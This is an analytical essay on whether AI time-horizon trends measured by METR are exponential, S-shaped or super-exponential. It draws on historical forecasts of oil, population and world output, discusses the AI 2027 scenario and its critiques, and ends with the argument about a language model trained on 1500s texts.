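A series of models is better evidence than a single model, but the gain is limited because METR tests them on the same tasks, so their errors are partly shared. While a logistic curve grows fivefold, from a tenth of its ceiling to half, the exponential it initially followed grows ninefold. If the original doubling time is seven months, this takes 22 months, and a straight line through the two endpoints on a log scale gives a doubling time of 9.6 months. METR's estimates of the doubling time ranged from 2.9 to 6.5 months depending on the starting year, so a slowdown of this size could easily go unnoticed.

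Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) point out in *Sigmoids behaving badly* that early data from a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, reveal a lot about its growth rate and almost nothing about its ceiling. The problem is worse if the curve isn't exactly logistic, the best-known kind of sigmoid. They construct a sigmoid that is purely exponential up to half its ceiling, so even unlimited perfect measurements below that point could not reveal the ceiling. They also simulate two epidemics in which a tenth of the population differs from the rest. The case counts are identical for 18 days and then diverge enormously, because the early cases come almost entirely from the small group. AI could behave like this if the tasks it has mastered so far, mostly ones a computer can check, differ in kind from those that remain.

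Fitted S-curves also tend to level off too early and too low. According to Sandberg and colleagues, they usually put the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling near twice the current level. Modis, who has long defended S-curves as a forecasting tool, explains in a contribution to *Forecasting* (2020) that fitting programs flatten the curve as early and as low as their constraints allow. He advises making several fits and keeping the one with the highest ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating any ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound.

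Such forecasts have a poor record. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Forecasters have repeatedly announced an imminent peak since then, but production has kept rising. A logistic forecast from July 2020 put the total number of Covid-19 infections worldwide at about 14 million, and within 14 months the count was at least ten times that. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* found that estimates of the final size of Zika outbreaks in Brazil stabilized only when the data ran slightly past the turning point. *Predictability* (2020), a study of Covid-19 in Spain, found that even after the peak, the date when cases would fall below 1,000 was uncertain by about three months.

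These results weaken METR's case against a logistic curve. METR rejects that curve partly because growth has shown no sign of slowing, but a ceiling three doublings away would produce hardly any sign. The same results weaken any claim to have found a ceiling on the chart at least as much. Knowledge from outside the data can help locate a ceiling. An epidemic can't infect more people than there are, and scores on a test marked out of 100 have to level off by 100, even if the ability being tested keeps growing. But the time horizon has no such maximum, which is one reason METR adopted it.

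### A ceiling fitted to METR's data

Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, of the University of Pennsylvania, fitted an S-curve to METR's data in February 2026. Their paper, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, uses the 15 models that METR counted as the most capable of their time, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR had reported that a logistic fit put the inflection point far in the future. The new fit put it in the past, at 6 June 2025.

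The paper dates the inflection but gives no ceiling in hours. We can estimate the ceiling from models released on either side of the inflection. Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of 110 minutes for o3, released seven weeks before the inflection, and METR estimated 137 minutes for GPT-5, released two months after it. The horizon at the inflection was therefore about two hours, which puts the ceiling at about twice that, or four hours.

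The paper also has a theory of why growth might flatten. It treats capability as the product of two parts:

h = γ₁·b·(1 + γ₂·r)

Here h is the time horizon, b is the capability of the base model, r is the capability added by training it to reason (zero for models without reasoning), and γ₁ and γ₂ are fitted numbers. Both b and r depend on the release date, and in the preferred version both follow sigmoids. The fitted inflection for base models was 21 November 2024, shortly after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, and the one for reasoning was 6 June 2026. On this account, progress in base models was slowing as reasoning became the main source of growth, and a third invention would be needed for the growth to continue.

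A theorem in the paper describes what happens when more S-curves multiply together. It takes k sigmoids with inflection points a fixed interval α apart, where α is at least 2:

f(x) = σ(x − α)·σ(x − 2α)·…·σ(x − kα)

Before time zero, f grows in proportion to e^(kx). Between the first inflection and the last, it is roughly exp(−(α/2)·(k − x/α)²), and after the last it stays between a quarter and 1. Differentiating the logarithm of the middle expression gives a growth rate of k − x/α, which is roughly the number of S-curves that have yet to level off. With five curves, the growth rate starts at 5 and falls by about one each time a curve flattens.

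So the theorem describes growth that slows in steps for a long time before it stops, whereas METR's trend has sped up since 2024. This mismatch arises because all k technologies in the theorem are growing from the beginning. In the fitted model, reasoning arrives partway through and adds to the growth rate. That fits the data better, but growth in this version doesn't slow steadily before the plateau, so there is no such advance warning of it.

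The main evidence is a comparison of the curves' mean squared errors, meaning the average squared difference between each curve and METR's horizons. I have added the square root of each, which gives a typical error in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Base × reasoning, both sigmoids | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
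| Base × reasoning, both flexible splines | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Base × reasoning, both exponentials | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The single sigmoid has by far the lowest error in the table, but the table measures errors in minutes, and the sigmoid is the only curve fitted by minimizing errors in minutes. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithm of the horizon, where being wrong by a factor of two counts equally for every model. When errors are measured in minutes, the newest models count far more. A curve that puts GPT-2's horizon at 200 seconds when the true figure is two seconds is off by 3.3 minutes, while a curve that is wrong about GPT-5 by 3% is off by 4.1 minutes. The sigmoid fit therefore gives up almost any amount of accuracy on the early models to get slightly closer to the latest ones, and a handful of models from 2024 and 2025 determine its shape.

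Logarithms are the better choice here because the measurements are uncertain by a factor rather than by a fixed number of minutes. A fit in minutes gives the most weight to the horizons that METR knows least precisely. The table also isn't really a comparison of curve shapes. The product of two exponentials becomes METR's plain exponential when γ₂ is zero, so it should be able to fit at least as well. Its error is eight times as large because the authors fitted the product models to success and failure on individual tasks instead of to the horizons.

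Ge, Bastani and Bastani acknowledge much of this. They tested every curve on the data they had fitted it to, and the product models have more parameters than METR's line. They call the comparison of errors unfair because the fitting methods differ. They also say that validating the multiplicative assumption requires substantial work, and that two components are too few to describe everything that has improved. They say they aimed to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible.

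The February title was a question about whether AI capabilities were increasing exponentially. The later version, *Position*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, states in its full title that they are not. Its abstract adds a call for better ways of evaluating forecasts but still disclaims any rigorous forecast, and the evidence supports that disclaimer much better than it supports the claim in the title.

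### The models that came next

Estimates for newer models soon cast doubt on the fitted ceiling. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, was already above four hours. But METR (2026) put the lower end of the interval at one hour and 49 minutes, so a four-hour ceiling remained possible. The paper is dated 9 February 2026, and METR added Opus 4.6 to its chart eleven days later. After METR's correction in March, the estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, twice that for GPT-5.2, the previous leader, according to Understanding AI.

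METR had changed its tasks in January, so the comparison needs some care. On the new set, o3 and GPT-5 had horizons of 2.0 and 3.6 hours, which would place the ceiling of an equivalent curve between four and seven hours. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was well above that range, but the lower end of its interval, 5.3 hours, was within it. The estimate also depended on the method. In a research note, METR got 7.2 hours when it left out the publicly available tasks, and 5.3 hours when it also corrected for errors in the human times.

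Claude Mythos Preview's result in May removed most of the doubt. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports an estimated time horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The central figure is very uncertain because only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, but even the lower end of the interval is above the fitted ceiling of seven hours.

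The two-part model is harder to test because its forecast only diverged from METR's exponential in about July 2026. Opus 4.6 exceeded both forecasts for February, so it favors neither. METR's November update is a better test, and it found horizons still doubling every 3.6 months. If reasoning had passed its inflection point in June and nothing had replaced it, growth should have slowed noticeably by November. The update shows no such slowdown, though a few months is a short time in which to detect one, and the finding of exponential growth covers only checkable tasks.

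These results refute the paper's fitted ceiling, but not the idea that a ceiling exists. If the true ceiling were 40 hours, Mythos Preview would have reached 40% of it at 16 hours, and the exponential matching the S-curve's early growth would have been at about 27 hours, well inside METR's interval. Someone refitting the S-curve in May could have raised the ceiling to 40 hours and claimed support from the same chart. But if the ceiling has to be raised every time a model passes it, the fitted value is no use for prediction.

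In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander ranks notable failures to predict when a trend would flatten. He puts the METR paper first. Second are forecasts, made each year, that growth in solar power would stall, and third are the United Nations' repeated projections that falling birth rates would level off. Alexander grants that every exponential eventually turns into a sigmoid, but he objects to assuming that it will do so just when someone happens to be analysing it.

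Alexander is a little unfair to the paper. He presents one of its curves as its prediction of the likely future, when the paper offers that curve as a plausible alternative. We also can't learn from a list of failures how often people correctly predict the end of a trend. But the bias that Sandberg and colleagues describe gives a reason to expect such failures, so the list probably isn't just a selection of unlucky cases. Alexander demands that anyone who predicts a plateau either give a model of what drives AI progress or start from a default rule about how long trends last. Asking for a model is reasonable, since no one could locate the ceiling from the fitted curve alone.

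### Several shapes fit equally well

Moss's reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reaches a more cautious conclusion from much the same data. Moss assigned each AI model an ability and each task a difficulty, with the gap between them determining the chance of success. Longer tasks are harder on average, but two tasks of equal length can differ in difficulty, a difference METR's method doesn't model directly. Moss then tried four different curves for how the ability of successive models changes over time.

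| Shape of ability over time | Parameters | Average date for a one-month horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential growth in horizons) | 2 | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 |
| Power law | 3 | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 |
| Quadratic (accelerating) | 3 | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 |
| Saturating (S-curve) | 4 | almost never | none |

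All four shapes predicted the existing results about equally well, but their forecasts are very different, especially for longer tasks. The straight line reaches a horizon of 125 years in 2032 and the quadratic reaches it at the end of 2029, while the saturating curve levels off at a horizon of less than a month. A commenter who works on METR's data objected that the record goes back to GPT-2, and that only a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit all of it. When Moss added the older models, the scores of the four shapes moved closer together.

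The S-curve, with four parameters, fits no better than a straight line with two, so the fit is no evidence for a ceiling, though it doesn't contradict independent reasons to expect one. As Moss says, the choice between the shapes depends on what one believed beforehand. Moss also warns that the intervals are too narrow, because the analysis treats the human times as exactly known.

Measuring AI ability by how long tasks take humans may hide a bend in the curve or create a false one. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fit a flexible curve relating the time a task takes humans to its difficulty for AI. They found that difficulty barely changes between two and 30 minutes, so going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A steady rise in ability would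 therefore look like a burst of progress followed by a slowdown, which a forecaster could mistake for an approaching ceiling. But horizons kept doubling at least as fast after passing 30 minutes, which suggests that the underlying ability began to improve faster, although Nguyen and Fithian don't draw this conclusion and don't challenge METR's exponential trend.

Testing curves on data they weren't fitted to is a better check than comparing how well they fit the past. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) repeatedly fitted eight curves to the earlier part of several records and scored their predictions for the next six months. On three of four measures, including METR's horizons, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, and the line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. This supports Ge, Bastani and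 Bastani's view that reasoning was a distinct source of growth, but it could not have supported their plateau, because none of the eight curves had a ceiling.

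## The view that growth itself speeds up

Extending a curve can also lead a forecaster to predict far too little. Imagine someone in the year 1500 who has good estimates of world output going back to the time of Christ and trusts the long-run trend. The economist J. Bradford De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present*, puts output at $18.5 billion in the year 1 and $58.7 billion in 1500, both in 1990 dollars. The growth rate between those dates is

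g = ln(58.67 / 18.50) / 1,499 ≈ 0.00077

or 0.077% a year, a doubling about every 900 years. If growth continues at that rate for another 500 years, output in 2000 is

58.67 · e^(0.00077 × 500) ≈ 86

or $86 billion. De Long's figure for 2000 is $41,017 billion, so the forecast is too low by a factor of 476. By 2019 the same curve reaches $87 billion, whereas Roodman has $74 trillion for that year, nearly 850 times as much. At 0.077% a year, the world would have reached the output of 2000 in about the year 10,000.

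De Long's early figures are partly guesswork. Different authorities give similar estimates of early population, but De Long warns that this agreement doesn't show the estimates are right. Estimates of income per head begin in 1820. From then until the Second World War, population grew faster when income was higher, so De Long assumed the same was true earlier and estimated income from population growth. The preferred series also multiplies income growth since 1800 by a further four, to allow for goods that did not exist in 1800. De Long calls this somewhat arbitrary, and without it the estimate for the year 1 is $69 billion instead of $18.5 billion.

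The table repeats the forecast with De Long's two alternative series, and with the preferred series using only growth between 1400 and 1500, when the population was recovering from the Black Death.

| Data | Growth rate up to 1500 | Forecast for 2000 | Too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred series | 0.077% | $86 billion | 476 |
| No allowance for new goods | 0.077% | $320 billion | 120 |
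| Constant income per head before 1500 | 0.061% | $66 billion | 620 |
| Preferred series, 1400 to 1500 only | 0.27% | $223 billion | 184 |

The forecast fails because an exponential assumes a constant growth rate, and the actual rate rose. Between 1950 and 2000, output in the preferred series grew 4.6% a year, 60 times as fast as before 1500. Better data would not have fixed the forecast. Even if the true output in the year 1 was half or double De Long's figure, the forecast for 2000 stays between $68 billion and $109 billion.

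### People, ideas and more people

Some economists think we should expect such changes. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, starts from the fact that an invention costs the same to make however many people use it. A larger population contains more potential inventors, and everyone can benefit from each invention. Kremer adds Malthus's assumption that better technology leads to more people rather than richer people, because the population grows until income per head falls back to subsistence.

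Let A be the level of technology and p the population. With a fixed amount of land, output is A·p^α, where α is less than 1 because each extra worker adds less than the one before. Income per head is then A·p^(α−1). If population always adjusts to keep this at subsistence, the growth rates of population and technology are linked:

(dp/dt)/p = (1/(1 − α)) · (dA/dt)/A

If everyone has the same chance of inventing something, whatever the size of the population, technology grows at a rate r·p, where r measures research productivity per person. Putting the two together gives

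dp/dt = (r/(1 − α)) · p²

This is the equation for hyperbolic growth with b = 1. The population's growth rate is proportional to its size.

Kremer's estimates broadly fit a growth rate proportional to population. World population was 5 million in 5000 BC and growing 0.03% a year, 425 million in 1500 and growing 0.25%, and 3 billion in 1960 and growing 2%. The fit is loose, because the population rose 600-fold over that period and its growth rate only 60-fold. Kremer also compared societies that had no technological contact with one another, and found that those with larger initial populations later grew faster in both technology and population. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on the shape of a single curve for the whole world.

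The economist Charles Jones objected that discoveries may not come so easily. In Jones's version,

dA/dt = r·p·A^φ

and Kremer's model is the special case φ = 1. Suppose instead that φ = 0, so that each invention adds a fixed amount to technology rather than a fixed percentage. If land's share of output is a third, the population's growth rate is then proportional to p^(2/3). That is slower than Kremer's version but still hyperbolic. If the population grows at a constant rate n for reasons unrelated to technology, however, technology settles down to growing at n/(1 − φ), which is an ordinary exponential. So the same assumption about research can produce either kind of growth, depending on whether extra output leads to extra people.

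### Why the population forecast for 2026 failed

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot had a similar reason for the hyperbola they fitted to world population in 1960. They argued that crowding holds back most species, but that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at dealing with nature. Their formula was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The date at which it becomes infinite had a margin of error of five and a half years, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026). Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster didn't really expect the human race to become infinite.

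The formula gives 26.6 billion people for 2020, while the United Nations estimate for 2024 is 8.2 billion. The formula closely matched the real population until about 1993, but comparing growth rates reveals the problem much earlier. In the 1960s the formula implied growth of 1.6% a year, and on Kremer's figures the population grew 2%. In the 1970s both grew about 1.9%. In the 1980s the formula implied 2.4%, but the population grew 1.8%. Because the population had got ahead of the formula in the 1960s, the formula didn't overtake it until the 1990s, some thirty years after the real growth rate had peaked. Someone checking only the number of people would have kept trusting a hyperbola long after growth had stopped speeding up.

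The acceleration stopped because people chose to have fewer children as they became richer, not because they ran out of food or space. The global birth rate is now less than half what it was in 1960. Kremer's model can allow for this if population growth is assumed to fall once incomes are high enough. More output then no longer produces more people, which ends the feedback loop between population and ideas.

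### Could AI restart the loop?

The broken loop also bears on a common objection to this view, that growth in the richest countries hasn't accelerated for more than a century. Income per head there has grown about 2% a year for 150 years and, if anything, has slowed recently. Tom Davidson accepts this in a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and dates the break in the loop to around 1880, when rising output stopped leading to larger families. Since then, the number of researchers has grown exponentially while growth in income per head has stayed roughly constant, as Jones's equation predicts when discoveries get harder.

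Davidson argues that AI could restart the loop if it can replace human labour in both production and research. More ideas would lead to more output, which would pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas. A society can build computers much faster than it can raise children, and the number of computers it builds does not depend on how many children people want.

A simple model shows why replacing labour matters so much. Let K be the stock of machines, including the computers that AI runs on. If people still have to do part of the work and their number is fixed, each extra machine adds less than the last, and growth from adding machines fades. But if machines can do all of it, twice as many machines produce twice as much, so output is proportional to A·K. Suppose society reinvests a fixed fraction s of output. Then, choosing units so that output equals A·K,

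(dK/dt)/K = s·A

With technology fixed, this is exponential growth. If technology improves as well, the growth rate rises with it, and growth becomes super-exponential.

Davidson counts growth above 30% a year as explosive, about ten times the present rate for the world economy. He concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation is plausible too. One serious objection is that no part of the economy is growing that fast now. Another is that a few tasks AI can't do might hold back everything else. In the best survey Davidson could find, every expert thought it 90% likely that growth in income per head would average less than 5% a year to 2100. Davidson gives this only moderate weight, partly because the survey showed the experts growth data since 1900 but nothing about the longer acceleration. They also rated their own expertise at only six out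 of ten on average.

Davidson doubts on theoretical grounds that steady growth is the natural default. The equation dx/dt = a·x^(1+b) gives steady growth only if b is exactly zero; otherwise the growth rate rises or falls. Many economic models have a similar hidden requirement for steady growth. Roodman (2026) likewise concludes that accelerating growth is easier to explain in theory than constant growth. But growth has stayed at 2% for 150 years, so something has kept it steady. One possible explanation, which Davidson takes from the economist Pietro Peretto, is that new firms keep entering the market and spread research more thinly, which cancels the tendency to accelerate. Davidson finds some of that model's implications implausible, such as the number of firms growing faster than the population, but thinks it makes long-run exponential growth a little more likely.

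Davidson's argument is about what would follow if AI could replace labour almost completely. It doesn't provide a date for when AI will be able to do that, and the history of output before 1880 provides no evidence about the timing.

### One accelerating curve or a few jumps

Kremer's theory implies a fairly smooth acceleration. The economist Robin Hanson interprets the same history as a few long periods of ordinary exponential growth, separated by jumps to much faster rates. Hanson (2000) used De Long's preferred series, with newer population estimates for the time before 10,000 BC, and described the series as a combination of three growth modes: hunting, farming and industry. The table gives rough doubling times for the three modes, calculated from De Long's figures rather than from Hanson's fit.

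| Mode | Period | Growth in output | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 1,000,000 BC to 10,000 BC | 32-fold | about 200,000 years |
| Farming | 5000 BC to 1750 | 250-fold | about 850 years |
| Industry | 1950 to 2000 | 10-fold | 15 years |

A new mode can grow for a long time before it noticeably affects the total. In the simplest version, total output is the sum of the modes, and its growth rate is the average of their growth rates, weighted by their shares of output. Suppose a new mode makes up a thousandth of the economy and doubles every 15 years. At first it adds less than 0.05 percentage points to overall growth, but in about 150 years it is as large as the rest of the economy. Hanson's formula also allows one mode to replace another or depend on it. In his fit, farming took over from hunting abruptly, while industry took over from farming more gradually.

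Hanson used the past jumps to predict another. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998) suggested that within about 50 years the economy might move to a mode with a doubling time between one month and four years. The 2000 paper, in which each mode grew over a hundred times faster than the one before, predicted a doubling time of weeks and allowed a century for the change. The inference holds only if the modes are real and the next transition resembles the earlier ones, as the passage quoted in *A note on historical economic growth* explains. Two transitions are very little evidence, and by the figures in the table, the first jump was about 230-fold and the second less than 60-fold. A jump the size of the first would cut a 15-year doubling time to about three weeks, while one the size of the second would cut it to about three months.

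Roodman returned to a single equation for hyperbolic growth but added a random shock at every moment. The shocks have lasting effects. A lucky century leaves a larger economy, which then grows faster, so the same starting point can lead to a wide range of histories. His estimate of b for world output since 10,000 BCE is about 0.55. The model predicts that output will almost certainly explode, with a median date of 2047.

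When Roodman fitted the model only to data up to 1700, it gave about a 10% chance that output in 1820 would be as high as it was, so the industrial revolution was surprising, but not extremely so. *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts, describes a crude chart that puts it almost exactly on trend, though the group says it has no considered view. When the model is fitted to the whole record, Roodman reports that most observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of its predictions. Only a fifth should fall there if the model has the right amount of randomness, so its predicted ranges are probably too wide, which makes the model hard to contradict.

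Even knowing that growth accelerates, the forecaster in 1500 would have guessed far too low. Suppose this person had Roodman's equation, with the modern value of b and no random shocks, and fitted it to De Long's figures for 10,000 BC and 1500. The forecast for 2000 would have been about $420 billion, five times the exponential forecast but still about 100 times too low. Growth actually accelerated much more sharply than a smooth curve through the earlier data would suggest, which favours Hanson's jumps.

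Recent growth has been much slower than the hyperbola predicts. On a hyperbolic curve, the time left until output reaches infinity is 1 divided by the product of b and the current growth rate. If output would reach infinity in 2047 and b is 0.55, the world economy should have been growing 6.5% a year in 2019 and should be growing nearly 9% a year now, but it is actually growing about 3%. The economy was ahead of the curve in the nineteenth century and has since fallen well behind it, which suggests that the curve leaves out something important, such as the broken link between output and population.

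Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, goes further in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), arguing that the early data are too poor to show a smooth acceleration. Kremer's population figures imply average growth of 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to the year 1 and 0.061% from then until 1500, which looks like acceleration. But if the true population in the year 1 was one and a half times Kremer's figure, the rates become 0.042% and 0.034%, and growth slowed. Even in Kremer's original figures, growth fell from 0.12% a year in the thousand years before Christ to 0.04% in the thousand years after, even though there were many more people to have ideas.

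De Long's output series can't settle whether growth itself speeds up, because in his preferred version he infers early incomes from population growth. When population growth speeds up, estimated output therefore grows faster both because there are more people and because each person is assumed to be richer.

Garfinkel also found that the model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth if one of its key parameters is estimated from more recent data. Based on some reading in the history of agriculture, he thinks the model exaggerates how much innovation drove growth before modern times. He concludes that we have less reason to expect explosive growth than people had supposed, though he considers it plausible that the industrial revolution was a change of phase.

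Even then, growth could jump again. If it has sped up enormously once or twice before, a steady rate since 1900 is weak evidence that it never will again. But without the smooth curve, we cannot derive a year like 2047 from the historical data.

### Super-exponential curves for AI

People have had much the same argument about AI's time horizons, with only a few years of data. Shortly after GPT-5 came out in August 2025, a user of the forum LessWrong called Valentin2026 posted *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates*. The post fitted METR's horizons with

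H = C / (T* − t)^q

where H is the horizon, T* is the date at which it becomes infinite, and C and q set the size and shape of the curve. (In terms of the earlier equation, q is 1/b.) The date depended heavily on q. It was 6 November 2025 for q = 1, 6 May 2026 for q = 2, and 15 November 2026 for q = 3, two days after von Foerster's doomsday. For q = 5 it moved to December 2027. The hyperbola seemed to fit much better than an exponential, and the author said the result shortened his own forecasts for AI.

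Another user, gjm, showed in *Hyperbolic model fits METR capabilities estimate worse than exponential model* that Valentin2026 had mistakenly fitted the hyperbola to the horizons themselves but the exponential to their logarithms. The same mismatch later made the S-curve's fit look better than it was in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*. With both curves fitted to the horizons, the exponential had a total error of 0.107 and the hyperbola with q = 2 had 0.209. With both fitted to logarithms, the hyperbola did far worse. Valentin2026 agreed and put a correction at the top of the post. Horizons have not become infinite on any of the first three predicted dates, which have now passed.

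An exponential, a double exponential and an S-curve looked almost identical on the existing data, and Gjm did not claim to have shown that growth would stay exponential. In Epoch AI's tests, a pair of straight lines outperformed other curves, including a hyperbola, on most measures. A single change of slope resembles a jump between Hanson's modes more than Roodman's smooth acceleration, although one jump in a few years of data could be the start of either.

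The most influential super-exponential forecast relied on a theory about tasks more than on a fitted curve. In April 2025 a group called the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI becomes better than the best human programmers in 2027 and soon much better than people at everything. Its forecasting model gave 45% weight to a version in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, so the total time for all the doublings is

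4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite about the end of 2028, even before allowing for AI speeding up AI research, which the model added separately.

In June 2025, a physicist who blogs as titotal published a critique of the model, pointing out that the starting horizon doesn't appear in the calculation above. An AI limited to 15-nanosecond tasks would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one that could manage 15-minute tasks. The project replied in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025) that the doubling time should depend on what the AI can already do, so a weaker AI should start with slower doublings. This is a sensible fix. If doublings speed up by the same 10% all the way from 15 nanoseconds, the weaker AI needs about 160 years just to reach 15 minutes.

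Titotal also objected that the curve had little support in theory or data, and that when run backwards it didn't match the horizons of earlier models. The project traced much of the second problem to a bug in its code, and paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. With co-author Eli Lifland's parameters, fixing all the problems moved the median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%, which is still high for something so important.

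The project continued to argue for super-exponential growth. It said that its earlier reasoning had been underdeveloped, but that it should have given the idea more than 45% weight. Its main argument is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, because no task would be too long for it. If AI reaches that point in a finite time, horizons must at some point grow faster than any exponential. METR makes the same observation. The second argument is that going from a two-week task to a four-week task mostly requires more planning and correcting of mistakes, and an AI that has learned to do this on one long project can use the skill on others. Short tasks depend more on specialized knowledge, which transfers less.

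The first argument is sound if AI does eventually surpass people at every length of task, but it doesn't establish when the curve bends. Horizons could double at a steady rate for years and then rise sharply at the end. Lifland guesses that the speed-up becomes substantial for tasks that take weeks to months. Based on his estimates of how much easier the doublings become, they should speed up by about 7% each between hours and weeks, and by about 30% each between weeks and years. So 10% is too fast, by his own judgment, for the range METR has measured so far. METR's estimates become unreliable above 16 hours, well below the task length at which Lifland expects a substantial speed-up, so the existing data can hardly confirm or refute his theory.

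A different measure may show the effect sooner. Because people often fail at long tasks too, *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* drops the fixed success rate and finds the longest task at which an AI is still more reliable than the people METR paid to try it. On that measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. Human-level horizons would arrive in roughly 2026 or 2027. The measure is closer to what the project means by surpassing people, but it is very sensitive because it depends on where the AI's success curve crosses the human one. If the AI's success falls only slightly faster with task length than people's does, a small improvement moves the crossing point a long way, and if the two fall at the same rate, there is no crossing point. Extremely fast growth just before the rates become equal is therefore partly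 a result of how the measure works.

We can check AI 2027's curve, without its separate allowance for faster research, against later results. The curve starts from a 15-minute horizon at 80% success in April 2025. By May 2026, the horizon should have been about 2.4 hours if each doubling took 10% less time than the last, or 1.9 hours if the doubling time stayed at 4.5 months. METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview was about four hours, so progress was faster than in either projection. The accelerating version implies an average doubling time of 3.65 months between April 2025 and November 2026, close to METR's latest estimate of 3.6 months for 50% horizons. A steady doubling time of 3.6 months fits just as well, so this agreement is no evidence that doublings are still getting shorter.

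Steady and accelerating growth should be easier to tell apart by November 2027. If each doubling keeps taking 10% less time than the last, horizons will be nearly 60 times as long by then as a year earlier, compared with ten times as long if the doubling time stays at 3.6 months.

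## The argument from a language model of the 1500s

Someone in 1500 who extended the trend in world output would have been wrong by a factor of hundreds, partly because nobody could foresee what people would later learn. The 1500s argument puts an AI in that person's place. It has three steps:

1. A language model trained on everything written by the 1500s would have recombined what people then knew, and would not have reached modern science.
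2. Knowledge grows in a self-similar way, so we stand to our future as the people of the 1500s stood to us.
3. A language model trained on everything written today will therefore not reach the knowledge of the future.

This wording is a reconstruction. People who publish such arguments usually defend the first step and then apply it to current AI without explaining why the two eras are comparable. They also disagree about whether the old model would be held back by a lack of evidence or by an inability to doubt what it had read.

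### From Galileo to Einstein

The most detailed version is set in 1633, the year the Inquisition tried Galileo. In *Theory Is All You Need*, Felin and Holweg (2024) imagine a language model trained on every text written up to that year, and ask how it would respond to Galileo's view that the Earth goes round the Sun. Aristotle, Ptolemy and many others had put the Earth at the centre, and Copernicus's book would be a tiny part of the training text. Felin and Holweg argue that a language model treats as true whatever its texts repeat most often, so its output would describe Galileo as deluded and treat the astrology of Tycho Brahe, the leading astronomer of the previous generation, as more credible. They conclude that language models cannot produce new knowledge except by chance.

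The argument is right that texts of the 1500s mostly described an Earth-centred cosmos. MIT Technology Review's *How AI is helping historians better understand our past* (2023) describes a digital collection of 359 astronomy textbooks printed between 1472 and 1650. Its centrepiece is Johannes de Sacrobosco's thirteenth-century introduction to the Earth-centred cosmos, which university students were required to read and which stayed in use after Copernicus.

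Thomas Wolf, a cofounder of the AI company Hugging Face, thinks the obstacle is obedience. He had always been a straight-A student, but as a doctoral researcher he found it very hard to question anything he had learned. Wolf's *The Einstein AI model* describes Copernicus as proposing a moving Earth "despite all his training dataset". Wolf thinks current models mostly fill gaps between things people already know, and he expects the field's present course to produce "yes-men on servers" rather than Einsteins. Similarly, he told Fortune (2025) that mastering the rules of the board game Go is impressive but inventing the game would be harder.

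The thought experiment also works with later and earlier dates. The training data of a model from 1875 would include Maxwell's equations and the periodic table, but every physics book in it would assume absolute time, and none would mention electrons or radioactivity. This version comes closest to the full argument when someone adds that some phenomena are still unobserved today. The writer Adam Mastroianni, quoted in Popular Science's *This AI thinks it’s the 1800s*, goes back to ancient Greece. When his AI is asked how to land on the moon, it replies that the moon is a god. But some Greeks disagreed. Anaxagoras taught in the fifth century BC that the moon was made of earth, and a model trained on everything the Greeks had written would have his view in its data too.

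In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind makes the most careful case that the models themselves lack something. Zahavy separates three kinds of inference. Induction finds a general rule in many observations, deduction works out what follows from given premises, and abduction invents an explanation for something surprising. Zahavy thinks language models are good at induction and rapidly improving at deduction, but cannot perform abduction.

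Zahavy's example is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Before 1915, Newton's theory had almost no errors to learn from. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that the mass that resists acceleration equals the mass that gravity acts on. The only known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet, Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no reason to replace Newton's theory, and might have added Vulcan to its model instead.

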